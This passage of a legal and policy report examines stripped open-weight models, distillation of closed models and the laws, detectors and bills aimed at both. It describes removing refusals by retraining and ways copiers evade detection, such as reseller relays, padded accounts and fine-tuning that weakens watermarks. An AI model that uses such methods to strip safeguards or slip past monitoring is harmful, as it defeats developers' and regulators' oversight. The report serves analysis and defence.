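American law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so a site can usually leave up a harmful post even after a complaint. A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense, and the uploader provides it, so Section 230 probably covers a host that merely stores a stripped model. No appeals court appears to have decided the point.

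The protection is weaker if the host does more than store the file. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court allowed a claim over an exploding laptop battery because the claim rested on Amazon's role in distributing the battery, not on anything the seller had written. A site that gives away files is less like a shop than Amazon. But some hosts run models on their own servers so that visitors can try them, and a victim could argue that such a host helped create the harmful answer or image.

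Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, which is why copyright notices work. It does seem to protect them from federal trade secret claims, because Congress specified in the Defend Trade Secrets Act that the Act does not count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes. In *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a federal trial court in Massachusetts relied on this to dismiss a trade secret claim against a website. So although the developer in case 3 may have a good trade secret claim against whoever uploaded a mirror, it has to rely on a doubtful copyright claim against the American site hosting the mirror.

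A doubtful copyright claim is often enough to get a model taken down, as Meta's notices about LLaMA showed. Hugging Face and GitLab, like GitHub, publish a procedure for copyright complaints, according to *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024). Only the copyright owner or its agent can send a notice. If the hobbyist altered a model under the MIT licence and kept the copyright and licence notices, the developer has no grounds for a complaint. Concern about the model's answers on nerve agents is never grounds for a copyright complaint.

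Newer rules with short deadlines require platforms to remove harmful images but not the models that make them. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, after a valid request from the person shown. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a similar 48-hour duty in a British statute passed in April 2026.

### The hosts' own rules

A host can ban models that the law allows. Hugging Face's content policy applies to model files and prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Civitai's policy in early 2025 focused on what visitors could see, such as sample images, and did not expressly prohibit models made of identifiable people without their consent. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Since 2024, GitHub has prohibited projects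 designed for making non-consensual intimate images.

All three policies concern sexual images. None of the three sites appears to prohibit removing a language model's refusals, and uploaders advertise the removal in the names of many of the models Garcia and colleagues found. Hosts have some reason to allow this, since researchers study such models and many users find that the original refuses too much.

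Hosts also enforce their rules unevenly. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found models on Hugging Face that broke the site's own policy. In July 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools that run on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman when plainly asked to. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation, Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

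### The British offence

In England and Wales, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act has matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

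The offence passed into law on 29 April 2026, but it takes effect only when a minister sets a date. In late August, the government's legislation website still listed it as not in force.

The prosecution has to prove what the model was for, but not that a person who possessed or supplied it knew this. That person has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Someone who makes or adapts the model does not have this defence, presumably because people who adapt a thing for a use normally know what the use is. Companies can commit the offence, and so can directors who consent to it. British nationals and companies can also commit it abroad. A host is exempt if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the model once it finds out.

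A text-only language model that no longer refuses requests falls outside the offence in almost every case. An image model further trained on abuse images clearly falls within it. An image model stripped of all its safeguards is harder to classify, because it can produce abuse images along with everything else but may not have been "made or adapted for" that use. A prosecutor would look for signs of purpose in the model's name, training data, sample prompts and advertising. If the hobbyist had removed only the safeguard against sexual images of children, the purpose would be fairly obvious.

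The same statute creates offences for tools that fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance, published in October, for police on these offences.

### The EU ban on nudification

A new ban in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

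The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, explains who is responsible. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make the prohibited material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, whatever the provider intended. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training and filters. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

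The rule on missing safeguards matters most for models stripped of their safeguards. It has no compute threshold, so a company that removes the safeguards from a general image model and sells the result as an app can break the ban even if the retraining took ten minutes. The original model's developer probably doesn't break the ban, because it only has to guard against users who get round its safeguards "without significant technical modification", and retraining the weights very likely counts as significant.

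The hobbyist may still fall outside the ban. It applies to AI systems, and a file of weights alone is a model, which becomes a system only when someone adds software such as an interface. Placing a system on the market also requires a commercial activity, as it does elsewhere in the AI Act, though an open-source licence gives no exemption from this ban. Private users are mostly outside the ban too, because the Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is a matter for criminal law. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

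| Stripped model | British child abuse offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that produces only text | Almost never covered | Not covered |
| General image model without safeguards | Covered only if someone adapted it for abuse images | Covered if a business supplies it as a working system |
| Image model trained to make child abuse images | Covered, including possession | Covered if a business supplies it as a working system |
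| Image model trained to make fake nudes of an actress | Not covered, but the separate intimate-image offences may apply | Covered if a business supplies it as a working system |

Stan relays the criticism that the ban misses the tools on Hugging Face, which do not have to be apps. The ban does affect hosts when read alongside the Digital Services Act, as Yokota (2026) suggests in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, although a host is not normally the provider of a tool that a user built. Since 2 December, someone who reports a tool advertised for undressing people can name the law it breaks, and a host that ignores the report risks liability. Reports about general image tools will be less effective, because the host would have to judge whether the tools' safeguards are adequate.

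### Copies that survive removal

Deleting a model works well if nobody else has a copy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled users about facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had built with their photographs. Everalbum had not published those models, so deleting its own copies could get rid of them.

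For a published model, the same order would cover only some copies. An American injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows of the order and acts with the defendant. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the file last month or a host in another country, so the developer in case 3 may need a new notice or lawsuit for every mirror. File-sharing networks, where users send pieces of a file directly to each other, have no central host to notify.

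Hosts can use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to automatically block new uploads of a file they have removed. This fails with compressed copies, because compression stores each weight less precisely, which changes the fingerprint but leaves the model's behavior almost the same. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, mostly uploaded by people other than the original's maker. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies remained elsewhere.

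Hosts could achieve more by focusing on the people who repackage models. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, while more than a thousand people made the originals. Removing everything from those three accounts would still leave almost 4,000 compressed copies, but it would make stripped models less convenient to use. That could matter because the number of programs built on stripped models rose as the models became easier to install, well before the surge in new originals.

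Strict hosts may also push some users elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) describes 156 add-on files that users of an anonymous forum shared in the second half of 2025. Each file is a small set of extra weights for an image model, and together the files targeted 141 female celebrities.

The British offence avoids part of this problem because it bans possession. Once it is in force, anyone who knowingly keeps a model built to make child abuse images commits a crime, even if every host has deleted it. Legislators could hardly ban possession of all models stripped of safeguards without criminalising the security researchers who study them and thousands of people who only wanted a model that refuses less.

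## Proof of copying and technical standards

Before a court or a host can act against the rival model in case 1, the developer must show that it is a copy. This requires proof that the queries came from the laboratory, that the laboratory trained on the answers, and that the rival model gained some of its ability from them. Evidence for one of these often does not help prove the others. For example, a payment record can show who bought a million answers but not what the buyer did with them.

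To win an American or British civil case, the developer has to show that its account is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor in a criminal case has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Cases 2 and 3 are easier to prove. A mirror's file usually matches the leaked file exactly, and hobbyists tend to name the model they altered. If they don't, an expert can compare the two sets of weights. *SELF* (2025), a paper on such comparisons, warns that they can produce many false alarms. With one method, a dishonest accuser can choose inputs that make unrelated models look alike. Comparing weights does not help prove distillation, because distillation does not copy the teacher's weights.

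### Who sent the queries

Anthropic's evidence in February included payment methods shared by supposedly separate accounts and synchronized traffic across accounts. It used request metadata to trace one campaign to individual researchers, and compared the timing of another with the suspect's public product plans. This kind of evidence has no obvious error rate, and Anthropic gave none. A court would have to ask whether anyone else could have used the same card or connection.

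Resellers make this harder, because the payment card and internet connection may belong to them. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes two campaigns that Anthropic reported in September. In one, more than 3,500 accounts made over 151 million exchanges in three months, and Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. In the other, a relay service passed on almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. Real users wrote those requests, so their content might not reveal the copying.

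When names and payment cards don't reveal a copier, a developer can look for patterns in the accounts' queries. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compared batches of 1,500 queries with a developer's past innocent traffic. Their program converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning, then measures how far the batch as a whole differs from normal traffic. It detected every batch that came entirely from a copier, with false alarms on 0.3% of innocent batches. When the copier sent only 5% of the queries in a batch, it detected 59% of batches.

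Khilar retested this detector on real chatbot conversations, where topics shift from week to week, and its false-alarm rate was 11.6%. Khilar's best detector looks for groups of accounts whose questions depart from normal in the same direction, and compares each group with the most coordinated innocent group from past weeks. On 17 weeks of traffic that Khilar had set aside, it caught simulated campaigns every week, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When the copier padded each account with ordinary questions, it still caught 50% to 96% of the campaigns, depending on the setup.

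A customer who used ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of maths problems also set off this detector every week. The simulated copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts, far more than they would at a large company, and Khilar found no usable detector when they made up 2.5% or less. Query patterns are a reasonable basis for choosing which accounts to investigate, but they cannot show who controlled the accounts or whether anyone trained a model on the answers.

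### Marks hidden in the answers

A developer can mark its model's answers so that another model trained on them inherits a trace of the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark, the pick depends on a secret key and the preceding words instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long text match it more often than chance would explain.

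Anthropic adopted the mark to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on labelling AI-generated text, not to catch copiers. The company started with models launched from August 2026 and has been adding older ones, so the answers in the campaigns it reported in February presumably carry no mark. The mark is also sparse in code, where changing a word may break the program. Coding was among the abilities MiniMax and Moonshot sought.

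*Watermark Basins*, by researchers at Meta, tests whether a student has inherited a teacher's watermark, using only the student's answers. The researchers had the teacher write answers under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it had never used with customers. They ran these answers and the student's through a small neutral model and calculated how training on each set would change that model's weights. After subtracting the changes that any competent model's answers would cause, they ranked the keys by how closely the remaining changes matched those from the student's answers. If the real key ranks first of the 1,000, the result is significant at 0.1%, because a model that had not inherited the watermark would produce it about once in 1,000 tries.

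The researchers trained 1,200 student models on watermarked maths answers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark's key used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. An earlier test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The largest student model had 8.2 billion weights, making it far smaller than Kimi K3.

The test does no better than chance when marked answers make up 10% or less of the student's training text, so detection depends on how much was copied. At 1,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges would fill about 65% of a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's, while 150,000 would fill less than 1%. The questions also have to cover the subject the student copied. Students that had learned maths from the teacher went almost entirely undetected when the researchers questioned them about code.

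Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to roughly the false-alarm rate. But a different test, using the student's weights and the teacher's original answers, still detected 82% to 97% of those students at a 1% false-alarm rate. The developer in case 1 might be able to run this test, because the laboratory published its weights and the developer may have kept logs of the answers. In case 4, the developer would need a court order to get the customer's weights.

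Developers can make a mark more likely to pass to a student model by strengthening it, but this usually makes the teacher's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces this loss of quality by favouring marked words that a student is especially likely to learn. When the new and older marks left the teacher equally accurate on school maths problems, a model that had not trained on the teacher's answers would show evidence as strong as the student's about one time in 100 with the new mark, compared with nine in 100 with the older one.

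Even a clear mark is limited evidence of copying. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", since Claude may only have translated or edited the text. The mark also does not identify the customer. A company's model could acquire it through training on Claude conversations that strangers had posted online, even if the company had never used Claude.

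### Fingerprints and comparisons

A behavioural fingerprint is a set of prompts to which a model responds in an unusual but consistent way. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes finding prompts that make a model reliably prefer one token to another, then checking whether a suspect model has the same preferences. The paper reports tests on five original models and around 700 suspects. The method looks for altered versions of the original's weights, so it suits case 2 better than case 1.

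Other tests try to detect whether a model was trained on particular material. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a method that, when given one question used in distillation and one that was not, ranked the used question higher 85.5% of the time. Older methods did no better than guessing. Asking a model to complete a text word for word is also unreliable, because a distilled model may keep the benefit of its training material without being able to recite it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that two distilled models could complete at most 3.4% of a set of maths problems from memory, although earlier researchers had reported 54.6% for the model from which one of them was built.

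A single answer provides weak evidence of copying, but the evidence becomes much stronger when an expert combines many answers. In *Poster*, a short conference paper, Chen and Du (2026) used a teacher model and 500 questions. They distilled 50 models by training them on the teacher's reasoning, trained another 50 on ordinary reference answers, and measured how well each model could predict the teacher's wording. They could barely tell the two groups apart from one answer, but using all 500 they identified every distilled model and wrongly flagged none of the others.

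They still could not claim a false-alarm rate below about 2%, because they had only 50 innocent models for comparison. If the suspect resembles the teacher more closely than all 50 do, they can say only that an innocent model would do this about once in 51 tries. Claiming a rate of one in 1,000 would take 999 innocent models, each of which someone has to train. The decoy keys in Meta's test are much easier to produce, since the teacher only has to generate more text.

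Chen and Du also assumed that the suspect model had trained on the questions they were testing, and that they knew how its developer had trained it. A developer accusing a competitor of copying might satisfy the first assumption if it had good logs, but it would rarely know enough about the competitor's methods to satisfy the second.

### Models that name the wrong developer

A Chinese model introducing itself as Claude does not prove copying, though people often treat it as proof. The web is full of conversations in which an assistant gives its name, and the training data of any model trained on web pages will include many of them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The 11 included models from Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, and a Baidu model that named "OpenCore AI" as its developer.

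Copiers can also remove the evidence by deleting such names from the training data. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) scored models on how easily they could be made to claim another identity. Microsoft's Phi-4, which the paper describes as designed to learn from GPT's output, did not score highest. A wrong name may justify investigating a model, but it would add little to a court case.

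### The false-alarm calculation

When copies are rare, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can still flag more innocent models than copies. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies of a particular closed model. If the test detects 86% of copies, it will flag on average 8.6 of them, along with 9.9 of the 990 innocent models, so more than half of the flagged models will be innocent.

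The table applies the published rates to the same 1,000 models.

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Copies flagged | Innocent models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with 50 innocent models | 100% | 2% | 10 | 19.8 | 34% |
| Mark using one preceding token | 86% | 1% | 8.6 | 9.9 | 46% |
| The same mark, stricter threshold | 79% | 0.1% | 7.9 | 1.0 | 89% |
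| Mark using three preceding tokens | 45% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |

The answer depends heavily on how common copying is. If only one of the 1,000 models were a copy, even the third test would flag non-copies more often than the copy.

The same test is much more convincing against a single suspect whom other evidence already implicates. A positive result multiplies the earlier odds of guilt by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the third test that ratio is 790, so if account records suggest a 50% chance that the laboratory copied the model, a positive result raises the probability to about 99.9%. The other evidence has to be independent of the test, so a developer that found its suspect by running the test cannot count the result twice. Trying many subjects and reporting only the best result is also misleading, because with 20 separate tests at a 1% false-alarm rate,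 an innocent model has an 18% chance of failing at least one.

All this assumes that the stated false-alarm rate is correct. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on another marking scheme, reports that under one way of counting, a nominal rate of 2.28% was actually 5.1% on Chinese text and 4.0% on German, because phrases repeat more often than the formula assumes. That matters when most of the suspects are Chinese. *TextSeal* (2026) reports the right kind of check, a test of its detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages. A defendant should ask for the same check in the language and subject of its own model.

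### What the copy owes to the original

Proof that a laboratory trained on the answers does not show how much they helped. Khilar trained small models on maths answers and found that the effect depended on what the model could already do. One that was already able to solve the problems gained 9.8 points on a maths test from 100 questions and nothing more from 900, apparently because it was only learning how to lay out its answers. Another, which started at 3.5%, gained 7.5 points from 1,000 questions and 15.9 from 10,000.

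A court could ask an expert to retrain the defendant's model without the disputed answers and compare the results. The expert would need the defendant's training data, its earlier weights and a lot of computing power. If the court can get those records, it may not need statistical tests to prove copying, because finding Claude's answers in the training data would settle most of the dispute. A court could compel the customer in case 4 to produce the records. It probably couldn't compel the laboratory in case 1, so the developer would have to rely on its own records and the published weights.

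### Copies of copies

Suppose a second company downloads the laboratory's rival model and trains its own model on the answers. The second company never had an account with the original developer, so account and payment records would not link the two. The new model might carry some trace of the original's mark, but probably a much fainter one. Meta's 1,200 student models all learned directly from the marked teacher, so their detection rates do not apply to a model trained on a student's answers.

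Statistical comparison might correctly find that the new model resembles the original without showing how the resemblance arose. Two models may also be alike because both learned from a third. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly proposes comparing a suspect with independent reference models, but independence is harder to establish once many developers train on one another's output. To accuse the second company, a developer would also need to test the intermediate model and show that the company used it.

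### What the technical standards cover

Technical standards could help by defining the conduct or setting a test that courts and regulators could adopt. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, imposes no duties, but it classifies model extraction as a privacy attack in which someone uses queries to learn about a model's architecture and weights. Distillation fits this definition awkwardly, since the copier wants the model's behaviour and may not care about its weights. The taxonomy also covers attempts to get round an owner's restrictions on use, though Kiribuchi and colleagues found that it had no separate entry for hostile fine-tuning.

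The second draft of NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, published in January 2025, advises developers to assess who might steal a model and to have expert testers try to defeat its safeguards. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses the original developer, with some suggestions for others in the supply chain.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but providers can use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must protect unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders, and report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. These measures do little against distillation. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable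 than one already available for download, and it ends when the provider publishes the weights.

The Code addresses safeguard removal more directly by requiring providers to ensure that their safety measures withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. For open-weight models, that should mean testing how the model behaves after retraining. The Code does not specify how much retraining a safeguard must survive.

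The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. Under these, developers that offer an API must control attacks through it, for example by limiting how fast customers can send requests. Such limits make reverse engineering harder, but a copier with thousands of accounts can stay under them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company follows it even if someone with little expertise could quickly remove the refusals from the company's model.

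| Document | Status | Addressed to | Test of whether safeguards last |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy | Voluntary | Anyone who builds or protects AI | None |
| NIST misuse guidance | Voluntary draft | Mainly the original developer | Recommends testing, with no pass mark |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary to sign, but linked to binding duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Requires robustness, with no pass mark |
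| ETSI baseline requirements | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them | Developers and operators | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Organisations that develop or use AI | None |

A useful pass mark would have to state what the attacker can do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that alters a model's answers to make them worse training material. Its inventors had tested it against a copier who asked each question once and trained on the raw answers. When Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tended to produce, the model trained on the edited answers was significantly more accurate. They want every claim about such a defence to specify how many queries the copier can send, how many different questions the copier has, and what the API allows.

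For safeguards in open weights, the equivalent would be the amount and kind of retraining they must withstand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues measured this for their filtered models, and a regulator could turn a similar figure into a requirement. The regulator would also have to decide whether the attacker may use a search tool to supply the information that filtering removed.

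## Proposals to punish or prevent extraction

A government can impose sanctions on a foreign laboratory without proving in open court that the laboratory copied a model. Officials can rely on classified intelligence and do not need the laboratory's training data. This makes sanctions attractive in case 1, where the developer would struggle to prove its claim and to collect any money. Since April 2026, the White House has promised to act against extraction, and members of Congress have proposed at least four bills. None appeared to have become law by 8 December.

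### The White House memorandum

Kratsios signed NSTM-4, a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", on 23 April. As quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it accuses foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In the memorandum, the administration commits to telling American developers what it knows about the attackers, helping them coordinate their defences, and working with them on best practices. On punishment, it promises only to "explore a range of measures".

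The memorandum creates no offence or penalty, but the day after it was issued, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Sokhansanj quotes Kratsios as calling distillation, when legitimately used, a "vital part" of creating open models.

*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises NSTM-4 for not naming the legal powers the government would use. It also faults the White House for leaving out computer chips. A laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects, and it can rent American ones in data centres outside China. IAPS therefore wants the Commerce Department to consider extraction when it decides who may buy or rent advanced chips.

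### What counts as an attack

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced a bill the week before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a model extraction attack as the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

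- get round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to build or improve another model.

The bill protects only closed models with American owners. The owner must have either intellectual property rights or contractual rights that let it control access. Because contractual rights are enough, the government would not have to show that copyright covers the weights or that the answers contain a trade secret, the points on which most of a developer's own claims would fail.

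The word "improve" makes the definition broad. The bill sets no minimum number of queries and does not require the new model to compete with the original. A foreign student who breaches the terms of use by training a small model on 500 of Claude's answers fits the definition, as does a laboratory that collects millions.

H.R. 8283's clause on access controls covers "contractual" controls as well as technical ones. It is still unsettled whether written terms alone can make access unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The bill would settle that question in the developer's favour, at least for sanctions. Its clause on credentials describes the false accounts in case 1 almost exactly.

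A customer can meet the definition just by breaking a developer's terms, even if it used its real name and paid every invoice. Microsoft bans using Copilot's answers to train any other AI service, so doing that would easily qualify. OpenAI's terms forbid only training competing models, so a customer who trains something that doesn't compete has complied with them, and the bill excludes training that complies with the terms. A company could therefore widen or narrow the conduct that exposes foreigners to federal sanctions by changing its terms.

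H.R. 8283 could also punish the breach of a term that an American court would not enforce. The bill does not require the broken term to be enforceable, and a court that follows *ML Genius* or *X Corp.* might hold that copyright law overrides a ban on training rival models.

### How officials could infer the purpose

Since a developer rarely sees what a customer does with the answers, the bill lets officials infer the purpose from the circumstances. It lists four kinds of evidence:

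- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries;
- a concentration on particular capabilities;
- the coordinated use of several accounts;
- a match between the queries and another model's development schedule.

Anthropic cited evidence of all four kinds against the laboratories it accused in February.

Innocent customers can produce some of the same evidence. In Khilar's study, one such customer tested a model from ten accounts. A company comparing its unreleased model with Claude would also send many structured questions shortly before a launch. The bill does not specify how confident officials must be before they infer that such a company was extracting.

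### Who could be an attacker

H.R. 8283 applies to "entities of concern", all of which are foreign. They include companies based in China or Russia, those with a parent company there, and those directed or controlled by such a company. Officials could add other countries from an existing export-control list. The term also covers any other foreign person who is conducting or attempting an extraction attack, so a Canadian company could qualify.

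The bill has a separate category for the resellers who supplied accounts to Chinese laboratories. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly helps entities of concern get around a developer's location restrictions, so American resellers are not covered. The bill exempts anyone who only disguises users' locations so that people can speak freely online.

An independent reseller in Singapore might also escape the harshest sanctions. The bill lets the president freeze the property of entities of concern, and a company that sells accounts but extracts nothing itself may not count as an entity of concern unless it has ties to China or Russia.

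### The public list and the sanctions

The bill originally put the State Department in charge of identifying attackers. IAPS reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee gave the job to the Commerce Department and approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April. Commerce would have 180 days to find out who had carried out attacks and how, and which governments had helped. It would report to Congress a month later, with annual updates for three years.

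The government would then have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. It could not reveal a developer's confidential information without permission. Being listed would carry no automatic penalty, though it might deter customers and investors. The Just Security article argues that the list would be useful mainly as evidence, because the public debate has so far depended on disclosures by the targeted companies. An official assessment could show how much a particular laboratory relied on distillation.

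H.R. 8283 would then require a committee of several agencies to vote on whether to add the attackers, and companies linked to them by majority ownership, to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list with certain goods, software and technology. Read literally, the bill limits the vote to attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. The assessment is due by day 180 and the vote by day 210, so if officials use all their time, the vote would cover about 30 days of conduct. It would not cover the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, although Commerce could try to list the firms involved under its existing powers.

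The strongest measure is a blocking sanction under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president may, but does not have to, freeze an attacker's property in the United States or in American hands and forbid transactions involving it. This power covers attacks identified in the first assessment. Food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work are exempt. An American company that paid a blocked laboratory could face civil or criminal penalties.

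H.R. 8283 would not make extraction itself a crime, and it would give developers no compensation or new right to sue. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that running the programme would cost $35 million through 2031 and require the equivalent of five full-time employees. It also estimates that the bill's penalties would affect very few additional people and organisations.

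### BLADE and compulsory sanctions

Two Republican and two Democratic senators, led by Bill Hagerty, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. It defines an attack in nearly the same way, but its penalties are mandatory. Commerce must add the attackers to the Entity List, including those whose attacks came before the assessment, and the president must block their property. The president can waive either measure by certifying to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest and explaining why.

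The Just Security article, which discusses only the House bill, defends optional sanctions. If sanctions are optional, the president can delay them, offer to withhold them if a laboratory stops its extraction, or use them in negotiations with Beijing. BLADE's waiver would preserve some of that freedom, but the president would have to defend each exception to Congress.

Compulsory sanctions make more sense to anyone who doubts that a president would choose to impose sanctions, because a laboratory that expects the next threat to come to nothing has little reason to stop extraction. The same article acknowledges that American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft have long been disappointing.

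### Antitrust law and shared warnings

Suppose Anthropic discovers that thousands of accounts share a hidden prompt and a few payment cards. The reseller behind them may also be buying access from OpenAI and Google, which could close its accounts at once if Anthropic told them what to look for. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the three companies exchange details about customers and then all refuse to serve the same customer, the arrangement could look like a boycott.

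The Just Security contributor, who works at the Law Reform Institute, thinks narrow sharing of this kind would probably be lawful. American courts would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But each case needs a separate analysis, and cautious company lawyers tend to advise against sharing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust rules still limited what the forum's members told one another about distillation.

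Cybersecurity companies once had the same worry about antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. The following year, Congress included an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for a similar statement about distillation, which they could issue without waiting for Congress.

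Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with sponsors in the House, proposed a statutory exemption on 23 July in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let companies share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Google and the Law Reform Institute support it.

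The bill would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, after giving written notice. This goes well beyond warnings about fake accounts. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent agreements to hold back products, and an established company could use a safety argument to slow a rival. The sponsors respond that the exemption does not protect anti-competitive behaviour, and that the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused it.

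If developers share alarms, an innocent customer flagged by mistake could lose access to every leading model on the same day, instead of losing one account with one developer. IAPS wants officials to study the legal barriers before proposing any exemption, and wants any change to protect competition and data privacy. Requiring developers to tell customers why they were cut off and let them appeal would help with false alarms.

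### NIST guidance and identity checks

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fourth bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides unveiled in October. The bill would have NIST write standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing on which open models depend. A technical agency might write a better definition than Congress and could revise it more easily, but the guidance would be voluntary.

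None of these bills appears to require AI developers to check who their customers are. H.R. 8283 only penalises foreigners who evade the checks a developer has chosen to make. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would impose "know your customer" rules on American cloud companies, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Banks follow similar rules, which require them to verify who is opening an account and often who owns the company behind it. Because the proposal covers renting computing power, it would make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train a model on American chips, but would not necessarily stop anyone from questioning Claude.

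Legislators could require the same checks for access to closed models. Checking everyone would burden millions of ordinary users and create large new stores of identity documents. Checking only heavy users would be cheaper, but copiers could spread their questions more thinly, as the relay service Anthropic reported in September did. Resellers also make checks less useful, because a developer may verify a reseller without learning who its customers are. The rules would have to make resellers verify their own customers and keep records.

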